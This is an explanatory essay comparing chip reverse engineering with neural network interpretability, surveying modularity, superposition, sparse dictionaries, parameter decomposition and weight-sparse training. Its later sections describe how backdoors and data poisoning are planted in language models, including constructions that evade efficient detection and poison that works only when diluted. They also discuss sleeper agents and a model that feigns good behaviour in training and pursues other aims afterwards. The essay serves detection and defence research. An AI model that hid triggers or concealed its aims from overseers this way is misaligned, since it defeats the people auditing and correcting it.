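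The procedure began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which configured the 100 cells. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It kept the best string unchanged and produced 49 new ones by recombining and randomly altering strings, favouring those with high scores. After about 4,100 rounds, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The experiment ran for about 5,000 rounds over two to three weeks.

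Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. Only about half the cells and wires had any path to the output. A program held the cells' outputs constant one by one, keeping each change if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells whose outputs could not all be held constant without harming performance.

Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. One cell's computed value went to none of its neighbours, yet holding that value constant severely degraded the circuit. A netlist would have shown the cell's logic as unused, and synthesis software would have deleted it. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

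Researchers later tried to explain the circuit. They drew it as ordinary logic, which divided it into three parts with feedback loops. While the input is high, the loops in the first two parts stop within 20 nanoseconds and the third holds the output steady. When the input falls, the circuit responds within 200 nanoseconds, and correctly, to the length of the pulse that has just ended. The researchers found no activity during the pulse that might have timed it. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart. The researchers guessed that a small electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon, but could not confirm it.

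They did explain the rest. The first part briefly oscillates in a way that depends on the pulse length, and the other two turn this into a steady output. The apparently unconnected cells all lay on or next to the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and changing the delays in a simulation had a similar effect to holding those cells fixed. The study also found that every input cycle resets the circuit, so an engineer who doesn't know how the timing works could still conclude that the circuit is unlikely to start malfunctioning after a long time.

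Thompson found the circuit's lack of modularity unsurprising, because nothing in the procedure favoured modules. Analysts could still divide it into three parts and explain how two of them worked, but they could not explain the third because of a physical effect that the logic diagram left out. A neural network largely avoids this difficulty, since its output follows from its weights and a known series of calculations, and a copy works on another machine. Thompson's circuit lost about 7% of its score when moved to another region of the same chip, although 100 more rounds of evolution restored it. But the circuit had only 32 working cells, so its partial explanation is weak evidence of how well analysis would work on something a million times larger.

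### Superposition

Each wire in a netlist carries one bit, but a neuron often has no single meaning. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can space the features' directions evenly around a circle:

- feature A: (1, 0)
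- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is the activation of neuron 1, and the second is the activation of neuron 2. If several features are present, their directions add up. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
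|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes through perfectly. Two together come through at half strength, and all three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 of every 10,000 inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each is present half the time.

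In the example, neuron 1 responds to all three features, and neuron 2 goes up for B and down for C, so grouping neurons into modules would mix up the features even if the computations on A, B and C were entirely separate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, sparsely connected one. If that is right, a network's features could form modules even when its neurons do not.

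### Early measurements of modularity

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured modularity from the weights alone. They used the size of each weight as the strength of the connection between two neurons, then used a program to divide the network into 12 clusters with a low n-cut. The n-cut is the fraction of each cluster's connection strength that goes to other clusters, added up over all the clusters. A division that ignored the connections would score about 11, because about 11/12 of each cluster's connection strength would go to other clusters. Small image classifiers with four hidden layers scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training.

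Training usually lowered the score. But a network with a few large weights and many small ones is easier to divide for that reason alone, so Filan and colleagues also compared each trained network with 50 versions that had the weights shuffled within each layer. The results depended on the type of network and its training. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the small classifiers more modular than their shuffled versions. Pruning 90% of the weights did not have this effect in small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters all over an image. Six larger image classifiers, trained by other researchers, were reliably more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled versions.

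The researchers also trained small networks to add the class numbers of two images placed side by side, a task that suits separate processing of the two halves. These networks were more modular, relative to shuffled versions, than networks trained on two images of the same class. So modules can emerge when the task has separable parts. But as with every method based on connection density, the clusters this measure finds may not do any particular job.

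Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used the functional definition. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that kept or deleted each weight, so that only those needed for one subtask remained. They checked for two properties of a good modular design, which are using different weights for different functions and reusing the same weights when the network needs a function more than once.

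Trained networks mostly used separate weights for different operations, but did not reuse weights when the same operation was repeated. Networks trained to add and multiply used partly different weights for the two operations, with multiplication needing 3.8 times as many. Another network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d. On their own, the weights needed for the first sum gave 100% accuracy on it and 1% on the second, which is no better than guessing among 100 possible answers. An ordinary layered network was still 94% accurate on the second sum after those weights were deleted, so it had learned addition twice.

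Chips also contain several adders, but these often come from the same few lines of code or the same library, so finding one helps an analyst find the others. If a network learns addition twice from different random weights, the two resulting arrangements need not match. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult to learn because the same weights have to carry data to the right place and also transform it. Chip designers separate these jobs by routing data through multiplexers and buses.

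The masks also identified weights in image classifiers that mattered almost entirely for one class of object. The same kind of result was misleading on the 6502. It is more credible in a network, because a network has no separate program, but it still locates a function without explaining how it works.

### Sparse dictionaries and circuit tracing

Researchers have more recently looked for parts other than neurons. A sparse dictionary is a list of directions, usually many more than there are neurons, which a program learns so that it can describe any set of activations as a sum of just a few of them. In the example above, a successful dictionary would list A, B and C. The program is usually a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to compress activations into a few active entries and then rebuild them.

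The rebuilt activations are imperfect, and the errors make the model worse at predicting text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with those rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

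A dictionary describes what a network represents but not how it computes one feature from another. Transcoders learn to imitate a layer's computation with a few active entries at a time. Circuit tracing then links the entries active on a particular input into a graph of how they contribute to one another and to the output. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* mentions results that include the steps a large language model takes in multi-step reasoning and the representations it shares between languages.

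The graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the original network. Gao and colleagues warn that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the method's own abstractions. The number of parts also depends on the analyst's choices. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged their transcoders from about 4,000 entries to 32,000, the transcoders used nearly all the new entries, mostly to split broad features into narrower ones. Some methods of clustering netlists have the same problem. Attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, have also been hard to analyse this way.

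### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues write each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ U<sub>c</sub>V<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>

Each piece c of a weight matrix measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction, V<sub>c</sub>, and writes a proportional amount in another direction, U<sub>c</sub>. Any matrix has infinitely many such splits, so the method, called VPD, looks for one in which each input needs as few pieces as possible and the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output.

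"Any combination" is a strict condition. If one piece adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so VPD has to count both as necessary. VPD searches for the combinations that distort the output most and trains against them. The condition also discourages narrow, redundant pieces, because switching them back on would distort the output.

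The researchers applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were used, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. The number in use hardly changed in further runs with between half and four times as many pieces available. This is some of the best evidence that an ordinary network has parts of its own, because the number of parts the method finds no longer depends on how many pieces the analyst makes available.

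Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. One responded to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". But the pieces did not follow the visible boundaries of the architecture. Each attention layer in the model has six heads, identical units that each select which earlier positions to draw information from. Every piece in the second layer's tables for selecting these positions spanned more than one head. Two of these pieces worked together across several heads to direct attention to the most recent words, and removing one greatly reduced that attention.

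The model again loses accuracy. The table gives its prediction error on new text and the point in its original training when it performed equally well.

| Pieces kept | Error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, others reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary pieces only | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The last row may look worse than it is, because small differences in error correspond to large amounts of training. A harder test raises more doubt. Bushnaq and colleagues let a program search for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unnecessary pieces, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from its original predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160, so these pieces still matter in some combinations. The researchers argue that complete resistance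 to such a search would not be desirable, but they acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust at 160 steps.

Their method also assumes a form of modularity, namely that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and that no one could divide it into functional units otherwise. The low number of pieces per position supports the modularity assumption for this small model, but only as far as those pieces reproduce what the model does.

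### Training a network to have simpler circuits

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed the training instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, as a logic gate does. They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark.

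For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Freezing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the model was not relying on a second copy elsewhere.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections serve other purposes, but there are still few enough for a person to examine every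 one.

A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this description is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs in this way is better evidence of understanding than labeling a neuron.

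The researchers examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent roughly a day on each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead, and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an explanation of their own, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues call their sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained sparse models to imitate existing ordinary models layer by layer, but the results are only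 preliminary.

### Which regularities of a chip have a counterpart

People design a neural network's architecture. It contains a good deal of repetition, and some of a chip's regularities have partial counterparts in it.

| In a chip | In a neural network | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bit slices | The same weights process every position in a text or image | The repetition does not indicate which neurons belong together |
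| Standard cells | Neurons in a layer usually apply the same simple function | Each neuron has its own weights, so there is no short catalogue of parts |
| Copies of a module | Layers and attention heads of the same shape | Training gives each its own weights, and one function can spread over several heads |
| A clock and flip-flops | Layers that run in a fixed order | The order separates steps of the calculation but not different functions |
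| Shared enable signals | No known general counterpart | The same weights often both route and transform data |
| One bit per wire | No counterpart in ordinary networks | Superposition lets several features share a neuron |

Neural networks lack counterparts to the chip features that help most with recovering multi-bit words, such as shared control signals. An analyst can see from a network's architecture where attention takes place, much as a library cell identifies a multiplexer, but the architecture gives no comparable sign of which neurons or directions form a unit.

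Trained networks nevertheless have some modular structure. They develop specialised weights without being designed to, and VPD found a fairly stable set of parts in a model trained in the ordinary way. But nobody has drawn the boundaries, the known parts often cross those of the architecture, and replacing a network with the parts found so far loses much of what it learned. Developers can make the structure clearer with weight-sparse training, but the resulting models are less capable. The ordinary model that VPD divided has 67 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number in a large language model, and nobody yet knows whether the parts of a model that large would be as stable.

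## Backdoors in neural networks compared with hardware Trojans

A backdoored neural network works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then behaves as the attacker intended. Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. They often do this during fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

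| | Hardware Trojan | Backdoor in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Usually an exact value or sequence of events | A word, phrase, image patch, writing style or topic |
| Payload | Gates that change a signal or leak data | Weights that produce a wrong label, an unsafe answer or another chosen response |
| Golden reference | A specification, RTL code, layout file or verified chip | The model before fine-tuning, if the defender has it and trusts it |
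| Who can insert it | The supplier of a design block, a toolmaker or the factory | Anyone who supplies training data, trains the model or can edit its weights |
| Cost of a false alarm | An engineer's time to examine gates or images | Rejecting or altering a good model, or blocking a harmless request |

A company that buys a model trained from scratch is in much the same position as one that buys a design block, because it has no trusted earlier version to compare it with. False alarms are harder to resolve than on a chip, since nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor by looking at a few weights. The company could instead treat every suspicious model, but Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that trying to remove a backdoor makes a model less accurate, even if it never had one.

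### Where a backdoor is stored

Hardware Trojans and neural network backdoors differ most in where the malicious part is. A typical Trojan is a separate group of gates, so an analyst who finds the trigger's output wire can fix it at 0 and leave the rest of the chip alone. Training adjusts a network's weights together, so a backdoor can be spread over many weights that the network also uses to process ordinary inputs. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

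Backdoors have some internal structure. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse autoencoders revealed separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through later layers and tracking the output language. These features resemble a hardware Trojan's trigger and payload. But features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly did not necessarily control the response, so finding the trigger detector may not be enough to disable the backdoor.

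Triggers can also be less exact in a neural network than on a chip. A comparator that matches one 64-bit value does not respond to any other, but *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful responses. This gives a defender more chances to find a backdoor by accident.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

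*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can hide some backdoors from every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing the application slightly.

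The first construction uses digital signatures. A secret key produces a signature for any message, and a public key lets anyone check it. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, even with all the weights, because doing so would require forging a signature.

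The same design would work on a chip. A SAT solver can derive an ordinary trigger value from the gates that detect it, but to trigger this backdoor it would have to forge a signature. An analyst might still notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features:

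h(x) = sign(Σ w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>)))

The trainer draws each g<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> at random and never changes them, so training sets only the output weights w<sub>i</sub>. An honest trainer draws the numbers in g<sub>i</sub> from a bell curve, while a malicious one uses a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, plus or minus a whole number of cycles. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this changes the sign of every term and therefore of the answer.

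The honest and malicious trainers differ only in how they draw the random numbers. A test that could tell their networks apart could also tell the two distributions of random numbers apart. Earlier work showed that distinguishing these distributions is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If those problems can't be solved efficiently, no efficient test can find the backdoor.

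This theorem covers simple networks whose first layer stays random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for one-layer ReLU networks, but left open whether either backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker's change can work out the key by subtraction. A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers. The noise must be larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise makes the model useless.

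### A game between an attacker and a defender

A defender might do better by checking each input as the model runs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this possibility at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation. They defined a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
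2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which.

The defender gets a full description of the function. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who chose it could take two functions that differ on very few inputs and call either one the original.

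With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

Here Θ stands for an unspecified constant factor, and d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching each possible combination of answers. It determines roughly how many examples someone needs to learn a function in the class.

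The defender uses the function they received to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, then learns a replacement function from these examples. The sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of containing an input on which f and f* differ, so the replacement usually predicts f's output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the output of the function they received. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and a function learned from uncorrupted examples is wrong at most 0.5% of the time.

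Learning can take far too long, so Christiano and colleagues also considered defenders with limited time. If a class of functions can be learned efficiently, a defender can also use the voting method efficiently. Defence is sometimes easier than learning. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and when inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check whether the path to the answer is unusually long.

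No efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits in general, assuming again that one-way functions exist, and also that an attacker can obfuscate a circuit so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits was the original. The attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random, changes its output for the trigger, and obfuscates the modified circuit. Even a defender who has the trigger can do barely better than guess whether the attacker changed that output. A Boolean circuit is a netlist without flip-flops, so the theorem applies directly to chips.

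The paper also includes a formula, found by Thomas Read, that hides a rare trigger without any obfuscation. With four inputs, the original and the backdoored version are:

```
f  = x4 AND x3
f* = (((x1 OR (x4 AND x2)) AND x2) OR (x4 AND x3)) AND x3
```

They differ only when x1, x2 and x3 are 1 and x4 is 0. Extending the pattern to more inputs makes the trigger as rare as the attacker likes. With random inputs, every gate still receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a search for gates with rare input combinations would find nothing.

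*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison training labels is in a weaker position. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is also a way of learning that rule. A defender with the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But reconstruction only works for a defender who already has many examples of the trigger.

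### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways to find backdoors in finished models. Reese and colleagues report that its evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, teams received labelled clean and backdoored models to practise on, then submitted a program that the evaluators ran on models the teams hadn't seen. The teams therefore had examples of the kind of backdoor to expect, but they didn't have a clean copy of each suspect model.

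Teams mostly used weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that would produce a suspicious response. Weight analysis worked best on small models, and trigger inversion was arguably the most successful method overall. The table gives the best results for trigger inversion in six rounds. AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

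| Round | Labelled models for practice | Hidden test models | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of a text, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 0.94 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Network security, February 2024 | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

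The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models, whose backdoors used fixed phrases and fixed responses. BAIT, one of the winning programs, relied on the responses being fixed. It tries every possible first word of a response and checks whether the rest follows with near certainty, whatever the prompt. Across 125 language models, most of them prepared by BAIT's developers, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code would have no fixed response for BAIT to find.

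The evaluators then took four detectors that had earned perfect scores and tested them on language models whose triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector performed close to chance. Weak backdoors had reduced performance much less in an earlier question-answering round, where the median fall in AUC was below 0.05.

False alarms persisted throughout the programme. A clean image classifier may cause one if it has learned to associate cows with grass, because an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Detectors also tended to overfit to one round's models, much as hardware Trojan detectors can memorise Trust-Hub's circuits.

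### Detecting an unknown trigger

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on 40 backdoored language models by comparing the average activations for prompts that did and did not set off each backdoor. The average AUC at the best layer was 0.935. It was 0.998 for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for those trained to respond at any later point. The evaluators needed labelled examples of the trigger, so the experiment shows that a backdoor is visible in the activations once someone knows what sets it off.

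Researchers have also tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave only after a trigger. Their backdoors survived ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers trained these probes on general pairs of contrasting examples that gave no information about the trigger, but they still had to choose a relevant contrast.

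The same paper describes a Microsoft scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, that needs neither knowledge of the trigger nor a clean reference. It identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The lack of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised some of its poisoned training examples.

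Other methods use a clean reference instead, as a chip buyer would use a layout file. One subtracts the original weights from those of the fine-tuned model and finds the main directions of change. It then flags inputs that activate these directions unusually strongly or weakly. Across nine types of backdoor, it detected the first use of the trigger between 56% and 100% of the time, with false alarms on about 1% of inputs. It required no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour.

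*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for backdoors without the suspect model's exact original. The researchers train a public model they assume to be clean to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy shouldn't learn the backdoor, and the two models should differ most on prompts related to the backdoor. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference for each of eight backdoored models. Their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order gives 0.17 to 0.31. With the one countermeasure they tested, an attacker who knew the method could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. However, the researchers had included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so the results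 may be worse on prompts chosen without the triggers in mind.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four human teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. Haselhorst and colleagues describe such audits as feasible but labour-intensive.

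### Poison that works only when diluted

A defender who has the training data can look for a backdoor there instead, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed why examining suspicious examples separately can miss it. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the unaltered model had produced for prompts without the name, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

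Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so training can link the German to the task instead of the name. Ordinary questions don't involve that task and therefore get English answers. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which makes the name the better predictor. Without clean examples, at most 4% of answers were in German, even with 20 times as many poisoned examples.

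The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but didn't rise under an ordinary one.

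The study did not test any detectors, but it identifies a way in which poisoned datasets differ from chips. An analyst can examine a comparator separately because it detects the same value whatever else is on the chip. But the effect of a training example depends on the other examples, so testing only the poisoned part of a dataset can miss a backdoor that the full dataset would create.

### Backdoors as a model of deception

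Some researchers study backdoors because they are concerned about deceptive alignment. A model might detect that it is in training, behave well for that reason, and pursue other aims once it detects signs that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares such a model to a backdoored one whose trigger is a sign that training has ended. Both models pass ordinary tests and misbehave on inputs that testers rarely try. Both need an internal mechanism to recognise those inputs, so a method that can find one such mechanism might find the other.

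Nobody plants a deceptive aim that arises in training. ARC therefore treats the training process as the attacker, but acknowledges that this weakens the comparison with backdoors. In the formal game, the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning. The voting defence might also fail, because learning a new model could reproduce the conditions that made the first one deceptive. Poisoning can leave crude traces that a deceptive aim arising in training would not. Most experiments also study models that misbehave as soon as the trigger appears, while a deceptive model might act gradually.

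Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as their obfuscated circuit, but a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They see more promise in methods that look for the mechanism a model uses to detect that it is in training, though they have few examples of such methods. Unlike the player in their game, the defender would also have a record of the entire training process.

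A clean reference may be harder to find. If the deception arose during the model's main training, there may be no earlier version that is both capable and trustworthy. Another model trained in a similar way could have the same fault, in which case comparing the two would reveal little.

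## The argument from chips to neural networks, premise by premise

The record of chip reverse engineering gives reasons for both hope and doubt about explaining neural networks. The hopeful argument has four steps:

1. A flat netlist hides its design much as a network's weights hide an algorithm.
2. Programs can recover much of that design automatically.
3. Language-model agents are making recovery cheap.
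4. Automated work could therefore make it feasible to explain a neural network completely.

The doubtful argument has three:

1. Chips are the easier case, because people designed them, their functions are exact and they consist of known parts.
2. Even so, nobody can fully explain a large chip from its netlist or guarantee that it hides nothing.
3. Neural networks will therefore be harder still.

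Both arguments are reconstructions from the evidence in the earlier sections, and nobody appears to have published either in this form. Several people have compared the two fields more narrowly. A web page about the backscattering detector built by Nguyen and colleagues compares a dormant Trojan to a misaligned objective that appears only on unusual inputs, and likens the detector to tools such as sparse autoencoders. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* contrasts the separate layers of a computer's design with the way training shapes a language model. Christiano and colleagues proved theorems about backdoors that apply to Boolean circuits. Olah's comparison is with software, as is the one by the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, who took notes on a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware (Nanda, in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering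 and Mechanistic Interpretability*).

### What there is to recover

Netlists and weights leave out similar things, but only a netlist began as a design that people wrote. Training may have produced an algorithm that people would recognise, or a vast collection of special cases that can't be described much more briefly than by listing them.

Nanda and Yona found a related difference between networks and software. Programs mostly represent their inputs in standard ways, so an expert can guess what nearby code does. For example, floating-point multiplication in image-handling code probably means decompression. In a network, finding the representations is very hard. A netlist lies between the two, because its individual bits are easy to find but it is hard to tell which bits form a word.

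Olah argues that finding these units matters more than finding modules. Modularity makes a program easier to understand, but a program written as a single giant function would still be far easier to understand than one whose memory nobody could divide into meaningful variables. The chip results fit this view, since LOCA's agents did better with groups of related registers than with densely connected clusters.

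### How far recovery has gone

The second and third hopeful premises hold for circuits of moderate size. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, the largest recovered circuit had 20,794 gates and cost about $25 a run, or an eighth of a cent per gate. At that rate, recovering a chip with 100 million gates would cost about $120,000, far less than designing one. Cost is therefore a smaller obstacle than the proofs that cover a whole circuit over time. These proofs become harder as the circuit grows, so the rate is unlikely to hold.

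The second doubtful premise also holds for published methods, but perhaps partly because few people want a complete explanation. Yona told Nanda that trying to reverse engineer an entire program is a massive waste of time. Experts make educated guesses, look for the part that matters and study only that part closely. Much hardware work is similar, including the search for the Mifare cipher.

The US military has been paying researchers since 2007 to work on guaranteeing that a chip hides nothing, so lack of demand doesn't explain why they haven't succeeded. Part of the difficulty is that opponents design Trojans to avoid known detectors. Ordinary training has no such opponent, so the history of Trojan detection may be too pessimistic a guide to networks that nobody has tampered with, though it is a better guide to planted backdoors.

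### Exact functions and approximate ones

If an analyst replaces a thousand blocks of a chip's logic with descriptions proved equivalent, the description of the whole chip is still exact. Explanations of a neural network's parts are approximate, and their errors combine. Suppose an analyst replaces a thousand parts with their explanations, and each replacement shifts the output by 0.1%. If the shifts are unrelated, they largely cancel and the total is about 3% (0.1% × √1,000). If they all push the same way, the total is 100%. A harmful behaviour could be made up of many such contributions, each too weak to seem worth explaining.

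Real-valued functions have advantages too. A single backward pass through a network, the same calculation used in training, estimates how much a small change in each activation would affect the output. Logic circuits have no comparable measure, because flipping a wire either changes the output or doesn't. An analyst who only wants to explain a network's typical behaviour can also ignore the many contributions that barely affect it.

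Strictly speaking, a network running on a digital computer is a Boolean circuit, since the computer stores every number as bits. But a 16-bit multiplier takes more than a thousand gates, so a circuit for one pass through a network with 100 billion weights would need more than 10<sup>14</sup> gates. Even a solver that could handle such a circuit would be of little use for judging explanations, because no readable explanation is likely to predict every bit of the network's output. The solver would return a counterexample for good and bad explanations alike.

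### Proofs and partial measures

Researchers instead measure how faithful an explanation is, meaning how well it matches what the network does internally. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes two kinds of test. In the first, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, then replace the feature's activations with the ones the explanation predicts. In the second, called causal scrubbing, they swap activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. In either test, if the model performs worse, the explanation has missed something.

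Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The test that Gao and colleagues used on weight-sparse models, described earlier, is also weaker than full causal scrubbing. By contrast, when the LOCA researchers rechecked 152 of their recovered chip designs with separate proof tools, the tools confirmed 147 and ran out of time on the other five.

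A network may also have more than one explanation that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained very small networks to compute logic gates such as AND and XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways. One search started with parts of the network that did the computation and looked for interpretations of them. The other started with formulas and looked for neurons that matched each intermediate step. Both searches found many valid explanations, even for networks this simple.

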